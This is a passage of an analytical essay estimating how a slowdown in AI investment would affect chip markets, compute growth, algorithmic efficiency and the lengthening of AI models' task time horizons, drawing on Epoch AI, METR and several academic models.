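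The buyer would also have to keep the machines working. McNulty describes a $5 billion loan to xAI that lets the lenders take over the company's 200,000-chip cluster in Memphis if it defaults, and then rent the cluster to other AI companies. She argues that the cluster's value would depend heavily on whether the engineers who knew its quirks stayed. If they left, a new owner could lose months of training time even with every chip intact.

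### The effect on chipmakers

Cheap second-hand chips would help their buyers but hurt Nvidia, which would have to compete with its own old products. In September 2026 a B200, a newer Nvidia chip, rented for about twice as much as an H100. If the H100's rent fell to $0.93 an hour and the ratio stayed the same, a B200 would bring in about $1.91 an hour, leaving less than $9,000 a year after running costs. Nvidia would have to cut its prices steeply to sell new ones.

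Equipment makers went through something similar in the telecoms bust. Spending on telecoms equipment grew by 17% a year from 1995 to 2000 and then fell by 24% in 2001, according to The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002). AI suppliers have expanded to meet much faster growth. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) finds that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% in a year. If Amazon and Google stopped spending, the four companies' planned total for 2026 would drop by about 57%. Some of that money goes on buildings and warehouses, but chip orders would probably still fall far more than telecoms equipment spending did.

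Nvidia could survive a bad year more easily than most telecoms suppliers did, because it is very profitable and has little need to borrow. But its promises to CoreWeave and other customers would cost it most when its orders were falling. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* raises the same concern about the newer cloud companies.

The shock would then reach TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, and the makers of the fast memory used with them, mainly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. These companies must plan new factories years before they need them. They would keep existing factories running, for the same reason that owners keep data centres running, but postpone the next ones. Phones and ordinary computers would still bring in money, so TSMC would probably keep improving its manufacturing, but with less reason to hurry on the parts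 that matter most to AI.

Nvidia now releases a new chip design every year instead of every two years. Suppose, for illustration, that each new design doubles the compute a dollar buys. With yearly releases, a dollar would buy eight times as much compute after three years as it does today. If Nvidia went back to a two-year cycle to save money, a dollar would buy a little under three times as much. By then, a developer that had saved two-thirds on old chips in the first year of the bust would have lost about as much from the slower improvement in new ones.

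Chip orders could stay low for a long time because the world's AI chips are new. In Zeoli's model of a fleet that grows by 50% a year, 61% of the chips are no more than two years old. Most would have at least five years of service left if their owners stopped buying in 2026, so people could keep using today's models into the 2030s. But the owners would need few replacements during those years, and chipmakers could not justify new factories until demand grew.

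## How much would progress slow if spending on compute slowed?

A spending cut reduces the number of chips that companies add each year, but the total keeps growing as long as new chips arrive faster than old ones retire. Developers would therefore keep gaining compute for years after a cut, but more slowly. The most detailed estimate of the effect on capabilities suggests that if compute grew half as fast, the length of the tasks that models can complete would also grow half as fast.

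### New chips and the total stock

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of these were running, if installation takes three months. The total sold had tripled in a year, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026. That would bring the total to about 60 million by the end of 2026, with two-thirds of it less than a year old.

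The table gives the projected total at the end of each year, in millions of H100 equivalents, under four assumptions about purchases. It leaves out retirements, which would be very small before 2031.

| Yearly purchases after 2026 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep tripling | 60 | 180 | 540 | 1,620 |
| Stay at 40 million | 60 | 100 | 140 | 180 |
| Halve to 20 million | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
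| Stop | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

If purchases halved, the stock of chips would still double in three years, but its annual growth would fall from 200% in 2026 to 33% in 2027. Even if purchases stayed level at 40 million chips a year, growth would fall to 67% in the first year and 29% in the third, because the same number of chips would be added to a larger stock each year.

The stock shrinks only when owners retire more chips than they buy. Suppose every chip lasts eight years, about as long as cloud providers keep them now. If owners bought 20 million a year, the stock would grow until the end of 2033 and peak at about 180 million. In 2034, owners would retire the 40 million chips they bought in 2026 and add only 20 million. The stock would then settle at 160 million, or eight years' worth of purchases.

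If purchases stopped completely, about 40 million chips would still be running at the end of 2033 and almost none a year later. The real decline would be more gradual, since some chips would fail early and owners who could not buy replacements would keep their old chips longer.

Half the money would also buy more than half the compute. Epoch AI notes that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so halved spending in 2027 would buy about 26 million H100 equivalents, instead of the 20 million it would buy without that improvement, unless Nvidia slowed its release of new designs.

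### A model of compute and time horizon

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model how growth in compute could have caused the growth in the time horizon of the best AI models. That time horizon, as measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. OpenAI's research compute, which they reconstructed from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, grew at nearly the same steady rate.

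The time horizon, Y, depends on effective compute, with C for training compute and A for algorithmic efficiency:

Y = F(A × C)

Better methods come from experiments, which need compute of their own, E. The model borrows an equation that economists use for research in general:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here dA/dt is the speed at which efficiency improves. The exponent λ describes how much extra experiments help. If λ is 0.5, for example, a laboratory needs four times the compute to make progress twice as fast. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. Dividing both sides by A makes this easier to see:

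growth rate of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

As A rises, its growth rate falls unless E rises too. Efficiency can keep growing at a steady rate only if E^λ grows as fast as A^β, which means that:

growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E

If a developer increases training and experimental compute at the same rate, the two equations combine into one:

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth rate of compute

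The number γ is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. If γ, λ and β stay the same, the growth of the time horizon is proportional to the growth of compute.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and use a value of about 0.95 for λ ÷ β. With these values, ten times as much training compute would make the time horizon 2.8 times as long if methods stayed the same. If experimental compute and research staff also grew tenfold and methods improved as a result, the time horizon would be about 7.7 times as long. So roughly half of the lost progress from a compute slowdown would come indirectly, because researchers could run fewer experiments.

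### The test on Llama and Qwen

The proportional result holds only if γ is constant. Whitfill and colleagues tested whether it is on two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share almost the same methods but differ in training compute, so A stays fixed while C varies. If γ is constant, the time horizons in both families, plotted against training compute on logarithmic scales, should rise along straight lines with the same slope.

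They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the other time horizons from benchmark scores. That gave 30 data points, covering about four orders of magnitude of training compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups, but the largest models fell below the line.

Meta trained its small and large Llama models on the same text, so the largest ones probably had too little data for their size. After an adjustment for this, the single slope explained 95% of the variation. A curve that flattens slightly as compute rises explained 97%. If the curve is right, γ falls as models grow. Two model families are too few to decide between these two fits, and Whitfill and colleagues don't treat the test as decisive.

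### The projected delays

To forecast time-horizon growth, Whitfill and colleagues multiplied the compute growth that OpenAI was forecasting in 2025 by the past ratio of time-horizon growth to compute growth. OpenAI expected its compute to keep growing at close to the old rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that.

With this slowdown, models would reach 50% reliability on one-month tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. They would reach 80% reliability on those tasks seven years late, but 50% reliability on one-week tasks only about two years late. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth has slowed.

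If γ falls as models grow, the delays get much longer. Using the curved line instead of the straight one increases the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven.

OpenAI's forecast didn't include the loss of a funder. If funding contracted, the slowdown would start earlier or be deeper, and would delay easier milestones too.

### What METR has measured since

METR's recent results suggest that all of these dates are too late. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to AI models and fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. The model usually finishes such a task several times faster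 than a person.

The table shows four of METR's results. The Claude figures come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and the last row comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which describes METR's latest update.

| METR's result published | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours |
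| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about a work week |

That is about a 17-fold increase in 15 months. According to Faisal, the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If that continued, models would succeed at half of one-month tasks by summer 2027, well before either of Whitfill and colleagues' dates.

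The latest time horizons are uncertain. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May METR warned that its set of tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. METR has since added longer tasks, but it mostly estimates how long people would need for them instead of timing people doing them.

The doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons themselves, and it matters more here. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. A consistent error in those human times could make every time horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more capable people, which the check could not rule out.

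Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another distortion. For AI models, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes, so raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This could have exaggerated earlier progress, but all the models in the table were already past that range, so it can't explain how fast they have improved.

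### Does the model still fit?

The doubling time has fallen by almost half since Whitfill and colleagues made their forecast. If their ratio still held, compute would now be growing almost twice as fast as before. But Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in both 2024 and 2025, and it expected about the same in 2026. So developers are now getting more progress from a given growth in compute than the model predicts.

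New training methods may explain part of the difference. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that developers increasingly improve models with techniques they apply after the initial training, such as refining a model for particular tasks. If these methods have raised γ, each unit of compute now produces more progress, and losing it would slow progress more. Another possible cause is that AI now does some of the research, in which case progress may depend less on growth in compute than it used to. Both are probably happening, and we can't tell from the time-horizon data alone which matters more.

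Progress may also be much slower on ordinary work than on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data that Google and OpenAI have published about their own employees' tasks, including data from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). It estimates that the time horizon on this work, at 80% reliability, is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations of METR's trend gave roughly nine hours and six hours, respectively, for the same models.

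Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. The more slowly ability grows, the longer a compute slowdown delays the next doubling. If ability at real work doubled once a year, halving its growth rate would delay the next doubling by a year, compared with 3.6 months on METR's tasks.

### If compute grows half as fast

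If compute quadruples every year, it doubles every six months. At half that growth rate, it would double every 12 months. According to the model, the doubling time of the time horizon would also double, from 3.6 months to 7.2. The table shows how long AI models would take to get from a one-week horizon (40 hours of work) to longer ones.

| Task length | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7.2 months each |
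|---|---|---|---|
| One work month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 7 months | 15 months |
| One work year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 20 months | 41 months |

In this case, even the harder milestone would be delayed by less than two years. But a fall in chip purchases could slow compute growth by much more than half. The next table shows how long each doubling of the time horizon would take if frontier developers' compute, which has been quadrupling every year, grew only as fast as the world's stock. It combines the earlier purchase scenarios with the proportional rule.

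| Yearly chip purchases | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at 40 million | 10 months | 15 months | 20 months |
| Halve to 20 million | 17 months | 22 months | 27 months |

On the present trend, the time horizon would grow about 1,000-fold over the three years. It would grow about sixfold if compute purchases stayed level and about threefold if they were halved. Almost all of the loss would come from purchases no longer growing, and halving them would add much less.

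These figures are probably too pessimistic for the first year or so. The proportional rule describes steady growth, but after a sudden slowdown in compute spending, gains in algorithmic efficiency would slow only gradually. Developers also need time to turn new chips into finished models, so the models they release in 2027 will depend heavily on compute they already have.

### If research compute is frozen

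If research compute stopped growing, researchers could still make progress by running experiments on the chips they had. The proportional rule wrongly predicts no progress in this case, so working out what would happen requires going back to the equation for algorithmic efficiency.

With E constant, E^λ is just a fixed number. Call the growth rate of A at the moment of the freeze g, and let A(0) be its starting value. The equation becomes:

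dA/dt = g × A(0)^β × A^(1−β)

Collecting the A terms on one side and integrating from the start of the freeze gives:

A(t)^β = A(0)^β × (1 + βgt)

Taking the β-th root gives the result:

A(t) = A(0) × (1 + βgt)^(1/β)

Efficiency keeps rising, but no longer exponentially. If β is 1, efficiency rises by the same absolute amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year before any slowdown, with a 95% interval of roughly 2-fold to 37-fold. That rate corresponds to g = ln 3.5, or about 1.25. With β = 1, efficiency after three years of the freeze would be 1 + 3 × 1.25, or about 4.8 times its starting value. Without the freeze, it would be 3.5³, or about 43 times its starting value.

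The next table shows how much the results depend on β. The last column gives the gain in time horizon if training compute is also frozen and γ is 0.45.

| β | Efficiency after 1 year | Efficiency after 3 years | Time horizon after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ideas never get harder to find) | 3.5× | 43× | 5.5× |
| 0.5 | 2.6× | 8.3× | 2.6× |
| 1 | 2.3× | 4.8× | 2.0× |
| 2 | 1.9× | 2.9× | 1.6× |

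A β of 2 is probably too pessimistic. If doubling the number of experiments can at most double the speed of progress, λ is at most 1. Since λ ÷ β is 0.95, β would then be at most about 1.05.

With β = 1, the time horizon would take three years to double, ten times as long as it takes now. Even if ideas never got harder to find, the time horizon would grow much more slowly than it does today, because developers could not train larger models.

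A developer could partly offset slower compute growth by moving chips from serving customers to research. OpenAI used about half its compute for each in 2025, so moving all of its chips to research would double its research compute, but only once. In the β = 1 case, that would raise the three-year gain in time horizon from 2.0 times to about 3.6 times. But the company would give up most of its revenue, which a developer short of money could hardly afford.

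### Human and AI researchers

The equation for efficiency leaves out researchers and treats experimental compute as the only limit on new ideas. Whitfill and colleagues checked how the result would change if staff mattered too, using estimates for OpenAI, whose staff was growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth would then reduce the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. If funding contracted, developers would probably hire fewer people too, which would remove that small difference.

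AI that helps with research could matter far more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

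Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling of speed from extra labour rules out the strongest claims about compute limits. If experiments had limited progress as tightly as some economists believed, additional AI researchers would have made little difference. He still thinks compute could become the limit later, and that some improvements in methods may appear only when developers train larger models.

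That is a fair objection to a model that ignores labour, but it doesn't show what would happen if compute were cut. Anthropic's speed-up came while its compute spending was growing about fourfold a year, so the AI researchers had many more chips to use. The AI researchers also run on chips, so a developer with a fixed supply would have to divide it between running them and running the experiments they propose.

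The model also excludes a feedback loop in which better methods produce better AI researchers, who find still better methods. Such a loop could speed up progress on a fixed stock of chips. Suppose AI replaced human researchers and its contribution to research rose in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. With β = 1 and the same estimates for OpenAI, which give labour about two-thirds of the weight in research, efficiency would rise about 11 times in three years of frozen compute, much more than 4.8 times but far less than 43.

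Progress would speed up only if labour's weight multiplied by λ were larger than β. In the OpenAI estimates, that product is about 64% of β, so growth would still slow over time. But these estimates are for research done by people, and a small group of AI systems that were much better at choosing experiments could change both λ and labour's weight.

### The compute frontier developers do not yet use

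Frontier developers could also grow by taking a larger share of existing chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 20% to 30% of the world's running AI compute, according to Epoch AI. The labs inside Google and Meta probably used another 15%. Smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and systems for recommending posts or generating video probably accounted for much of the rest.

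OpenAI and Anthropic together held about 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute, and their share has been growing. In Epoch AI's illustration, they start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples, so their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

If chip purchases stopped growing, this buffer would run out much sooner. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together had a quarter of the world's compute at the end of 2026 and continued to quadruple theirs every year. They would need every AI chip in the world after about 18 months if purchases stayed level, 15 months if purchases halved, and 12 months if purchases stopped. If all five frontier developers tried to grow this fast, the buffer would last less than a year.

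No developer could get all of these chips. Meta, for example, needs many of its own for its advertising business. Other companies would have to stop using theirs or accept a higher offer. Epoch AI thinks demand from OpenAI and Anthropic was the most likely cause of a 30% rise in the cost of renting chips during the first months of 2026.

The buffer would help most if the hyperscalers stopped buying chips while customers kept paying for AI. Anthropic could then outbid smaller companies for capacity. If investors instead abandoned OpenAI, its share might pass to Anthropic or Google.

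Spare chips spread across many sites would be hard to combine for one large training run. But a developer could use them to serve customers and keep its biggest clusters for training, or run many small experiments on them. So they could support research for a while even if nobody could build a larger cluster.

Frontier developers will probably exhaust this buffer within a few years even if no funder withdraws. After that, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if world compute production grew as fast. Epoch AI calculates that capital spending would then have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Losing a large funder would therefore bring forward a slowdown that is already likely, and the progress lost would be less than a comparison with today's trend suggests.

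## Can better algorithms and automated research replace spending?

A developer that can't afford more chips can still try to get more out of the ones it has. Since 2012, better methods have cut the compute needed for a given capability by roughly two-thirds a year, and AI systems now help find new methods. But part of that yearly gain appeared only because developers kept using the methods on larger amounts of compute, so the gain would shrink if spending stopped growing.

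### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by comparing how much compute two methods need to reach the same capability. If an old method needs 10²⁴ operations and a new one needs 10²³, the new one is ten times as efficient. Capability is usually measured by loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match the loss of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

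In the best-known historical estimate, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) compared hundreds of published language models and found that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, doubling about every eight months. The 22,000-fold figure may be ten times too high, because better methods and bigger budgets tended to arrive together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

Newer estimates vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fits a trend line through the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also cites a guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

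| Estimate | Gain per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8× | Initial training, 2012–2023 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3.5× | All methods |
| Amodei, 2025 | about 4× | His overall guess |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | up to 10× or more | All methods, including better data |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | 60× | Matching an existing model |

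The 60-fold figure relies on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers probably used far more compute than the best methods required. Later developers could match those models with much less compute just by using the best existing methods, so these savings are weak evidence of how fast the best methods improve.

The price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen even faster, by 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. Cheaper chips and competition between sellers explain part of this. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites an analysis that removed both effects and estimated that better algorithms cut the price about threefold a year. At that rate, an answer that costs ten cents today would cost about one cent in two years on the same chips. So a drop in funding is unlikely to make today's capabilities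 unaffordable, even if nobody buys new hardware.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which methods produced the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small language models, changing one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes improved efficiency less than twofold. The gains also overlapped, so all the changes together improved efficiency only 7.9-fold over an older design, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate results.

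The researchers then trained models of different sizes to see whether the gains grew with compute. Most did not, with the big exception of the gain from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at a high loss and 29-fold at a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach. Extrapolating the trend to about 10²² operations, the compute of a notable 2023 model, gives a 352-fold advantage.

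Correcting how developers divide compute between model size and training text contributed another 3.7-fold gain, and everything else contributed 2.6-fold. All the gains multiply to about 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale. For a model trained with only 10¹⁶ operations, the total could be as low as 20-fold. Over 11 years, the larger total works out to efficiency growing 2.1-fold a year, and the smaller to 1.3-fold.

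Some of this 88% of progress would remain even if compute stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer was already about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at 2017 compute levels. A developer that froze its budget that year would still have received this gain and missed only its later growth.

The frozen-compute calculation in the previous section needs adjusting downward. It assumed that efficiency was growing 3.5-fold a year when the freeze began, and gave a 4.8-fold gain after three years if ideas get steadily harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the scale experiments as showing that efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. If a freeze reduced growth in the same proportion, efficiency would rise only about 2.7-fold in three years. That is probably too low for a developer whose compute is frozen at a high level,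 because new methods would still work better at that scale than on a tiny model. A three-year gain between 2.7-fold and 4.8-fold seems reasonable.

The 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation, because the largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, about 14,000 times fewer than Llama 3.1 405B. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the key exponent by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain, but the total was different. The study also covers only the years up to 2023, before reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts, became a major part of training.

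Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that developers found methods that suit large budgets because they had large budgets. If money became scarce, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work well on a fixed number of chips, though nobody knows how many such methods exist.

### What it costs to find a new method

Finding a new method has often taken little compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he estimated the operations and hardware used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

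The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on eight chips. Repeating them would cost about $120 at October 2026 chip rental prices and the 25% utilisation assumed earlier. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations because they make the same calculation run faster, although testing them can require many chips at once. Researchers could have developed about half of the innovations with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or with eight H100s.

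Among innovations that needed significant compute, the number of operations used grew 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median one will take about 10²⁴ operations in 2028, which would cost $3 million at October's rental prices. If OpenAI is spending $22 billion on experiments this year, as estimated earlier, that would pay for about 7,000 such projects. A frontier developer whose compute stopped growing would therefore still have plenty for this kind of research.

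Barnett counts only published experiments, so his figures leave out failed attempts. They also leave out later tests at larger scale, and he gives a twofold improvement in speed the same weight as the Transformer. These omissions matter because recognising a method's value can cost much more than inventing it. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a University of Chicago team's finding that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. In 2017, $120 of computing was enough to show that the Transformer worked, but showing how much better it was than the alternatives took years of growing budgets.

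### The argument for small budgets

A paper published a few months before the scale experiments, and led by the same researcher, reaches a much more hopeful conclusion for developers with little money. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that a developer with a fixed budget will eventually come close to the leaders, because each extra unit of compute improves a model less than the one before. They start from a standard equation for loss, where C is effective compute:

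loss = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7. Each tenfold increase in C removes about 30% of whatever remains above that floor.

They compare two developers that both start with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ operations. Hardware gives each of them 1.4 times as much compute per dollar every year, and better algorithms multiply that by 2.8. One developer keeps its budget fixed, so its effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year. The leader also raises its spending 3.6-fold a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. After t years the gap in loss is:

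gap = 1,070 × [(3.9^t × 10²⁰)^(−0.155) − (14^t × 10²⁰)^(−0.155)]

The gap grows for 3.3 years, then shrinks as both developers approach the floor. With an older estimate of how loss responds to compute, it starts to shrink after about ten years.

The table's third column shows this gap. The fourth shows the gap recalculated with the slower algorithmic progress that the later experiments found at small scale, 1.5-fold a year for the fixed budget and 2.5-fold for the leader. The last column applies the previous section's estimate that a 1% rise in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by 0.45%.

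| Years | Leader's spending ÷ fixed budget | Gap in loss, equal algorithmic progress | Gap in loss, slower progress at small scale | Leader's time horizon ÷ other developer's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 46 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 580 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 18 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.09 | 0.25 | about 300 |

If algorithms improve more slowly at small scale, the gap after ten years is nearly three times as large. The gap eventually closes, but only after the leader has increased its spending enormously.

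The last column shows a more serious problem. After five years, the small developer is catching up in loss but falling further behind every year in the length of task its models can complete. Both results come from the same growth in compute, so the argument depends on whether a small difference in loss means a small difference in ability.

Better algorithms and automated research don't seem to replace spending at the frontier. According to the scaling equation, increasing training compute from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations lowers the loss by only 0.04. Yet Whitfill and colleagues found that ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon, the length of tasks a model can complete, about 2.8 times as long. Long tasks magnify small differences because one mistake can ruin them. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without an error 37% of the time, compared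 with 13% for a model that gets each step right 98% of the time.

Gundlach and colleagues recognise much of this in *Meek Models*. They show that a leader keeps its advantage longer on tasks with several steps, and they point out that the small part of a text involving arithmetic can require a new skill. They are also unsure whether the result applies to reinforcement learning, where models can learn things that human text doesn't contain. Reinforcement learning was a side issue for the older models they had data on, but it is central to the models of 2026.

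The argument is also weaker if the leaders themselves lose funding. The fixed-budget developer gets a 2.8-fold improvement in algorithms every year without paying for it, but in practice much of that improvement comes from research by companies with far larger budgets. The argument is therefore good evidence that a developer can follow a well-funded frontier cheaply, but much weaker evidence that the frontier would keep advancing if nobody funded it well.

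### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer financed by a hedge fund, is the usual example of a company getting strong results with less money. Its technical report on DeepSeek-V3, published in December 2024, put the cost of training at $5.576 million. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model performed about as well as the best models American companies were selling.

The figure is 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Initial training took 2.664 million of those hours. Adapting the model to longer texts took 119,000, and training it to follow instructions took 5,000.

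DeepSeek's figure is believable for what it covers. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each piece of text and was trained on 14.8 trillion pieces. A common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per piece, gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek would have needed to use about 34% of its chips' peak capacity of 10¹⁵ operations per second each, which is good but not extraordinary.

However, the report states that the total leaves out earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the chips. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s. These would have cost about $80 million at the $40,000 per chip used earlier for the similar H100, which includes servers and networking. If the final run took the same share of research compute as at Z.ai or MiniMax, DeepSeek spent $24 million to $46 million on research compute for this model.

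DeepSeek as a whole spent much more than its published training costs. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, though DeepSeek has not confirmed this. DeepSeek later reported a training cost of $294,000 for R1, the reasoning model that made it famous, but that figure covers only the additional training that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1.

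DeepSeek shows that scarcity can change what researchers work on. American export rules kept it from buying the best chips, so it used the H800, which exchanges data with other chips more slowly than the H100. DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that moved data while the chips were calculating, and did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers to save time and memory. They also used a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model processes each piece of text. Even so, the founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's main problem was getting advanced chips.

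Barnett found that DeepSeek had developed only 5 of the 17 innovations he catalogued for DeepSeek-V3. The other 12 came from researchers elsewhere who had published their methods. He thinks even DeepSeek's 5 is too high a share, because developers tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek is therefore an example of what *Meek Models* predicts, a developer with a modest budget staying close to a frontier that others were paying to advance.

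### AI systems as researchers

AI systems could also develop the methods. The best evidence that AI already speeds up AI research is METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, compute, staff numbers and AI use.

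On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was 1.4 times. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

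METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

A rough check suggests that a speed-up of 1.9 may be too high for AI progress in general. Benchmark indexes of this kind rise roughly with the logarithm of effective compute. Suppose compute had been growing fourfold a year and efficiency 3.5-fold, so effective compute grew 14-fold. Progress at 1.9 times that speed would mean effective compute growing by a factor of 14^1.9, or about 150, each year. If compute still grew fourfold, efficiency would have had to grow 38-fold. With a speed-up of 1.4, efficiency would have grown about tenfold, which is much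 closer to the recent estimates.

Even a 1.4-fold speed-up from AI help would help a great deal in a funding contraction. If a developer's compute grew half as fast as before, the proportional rule implies that this speed-up would let the developer advance at 70% of its 2024–25 pace, rather than 50%. A 1.9-fold speed-up would raise that to 95%, though the developer would still be much slower than one with both AI help and fast-growing compute.

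### Do AI researchers need more chips?

That calculation assumes AI researchers would be just as useful with fewer chips to experiment on. There is little direct evidence either way. Cunningham and colleagues report an inconclusive attempt to estimate how easily research labour can replace experimental compute, using past changes in their relative prices.

Bottlenecks can limit the gains from faster coding. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that this has plausibly more than doubled what each researcher can do. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and the other half can't be shortened, coding eight times as fast makes the whole job only 1.8 times as fast. The company's total speed-up is smaller still if its researchers must then wait for chips to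 run their experiments.

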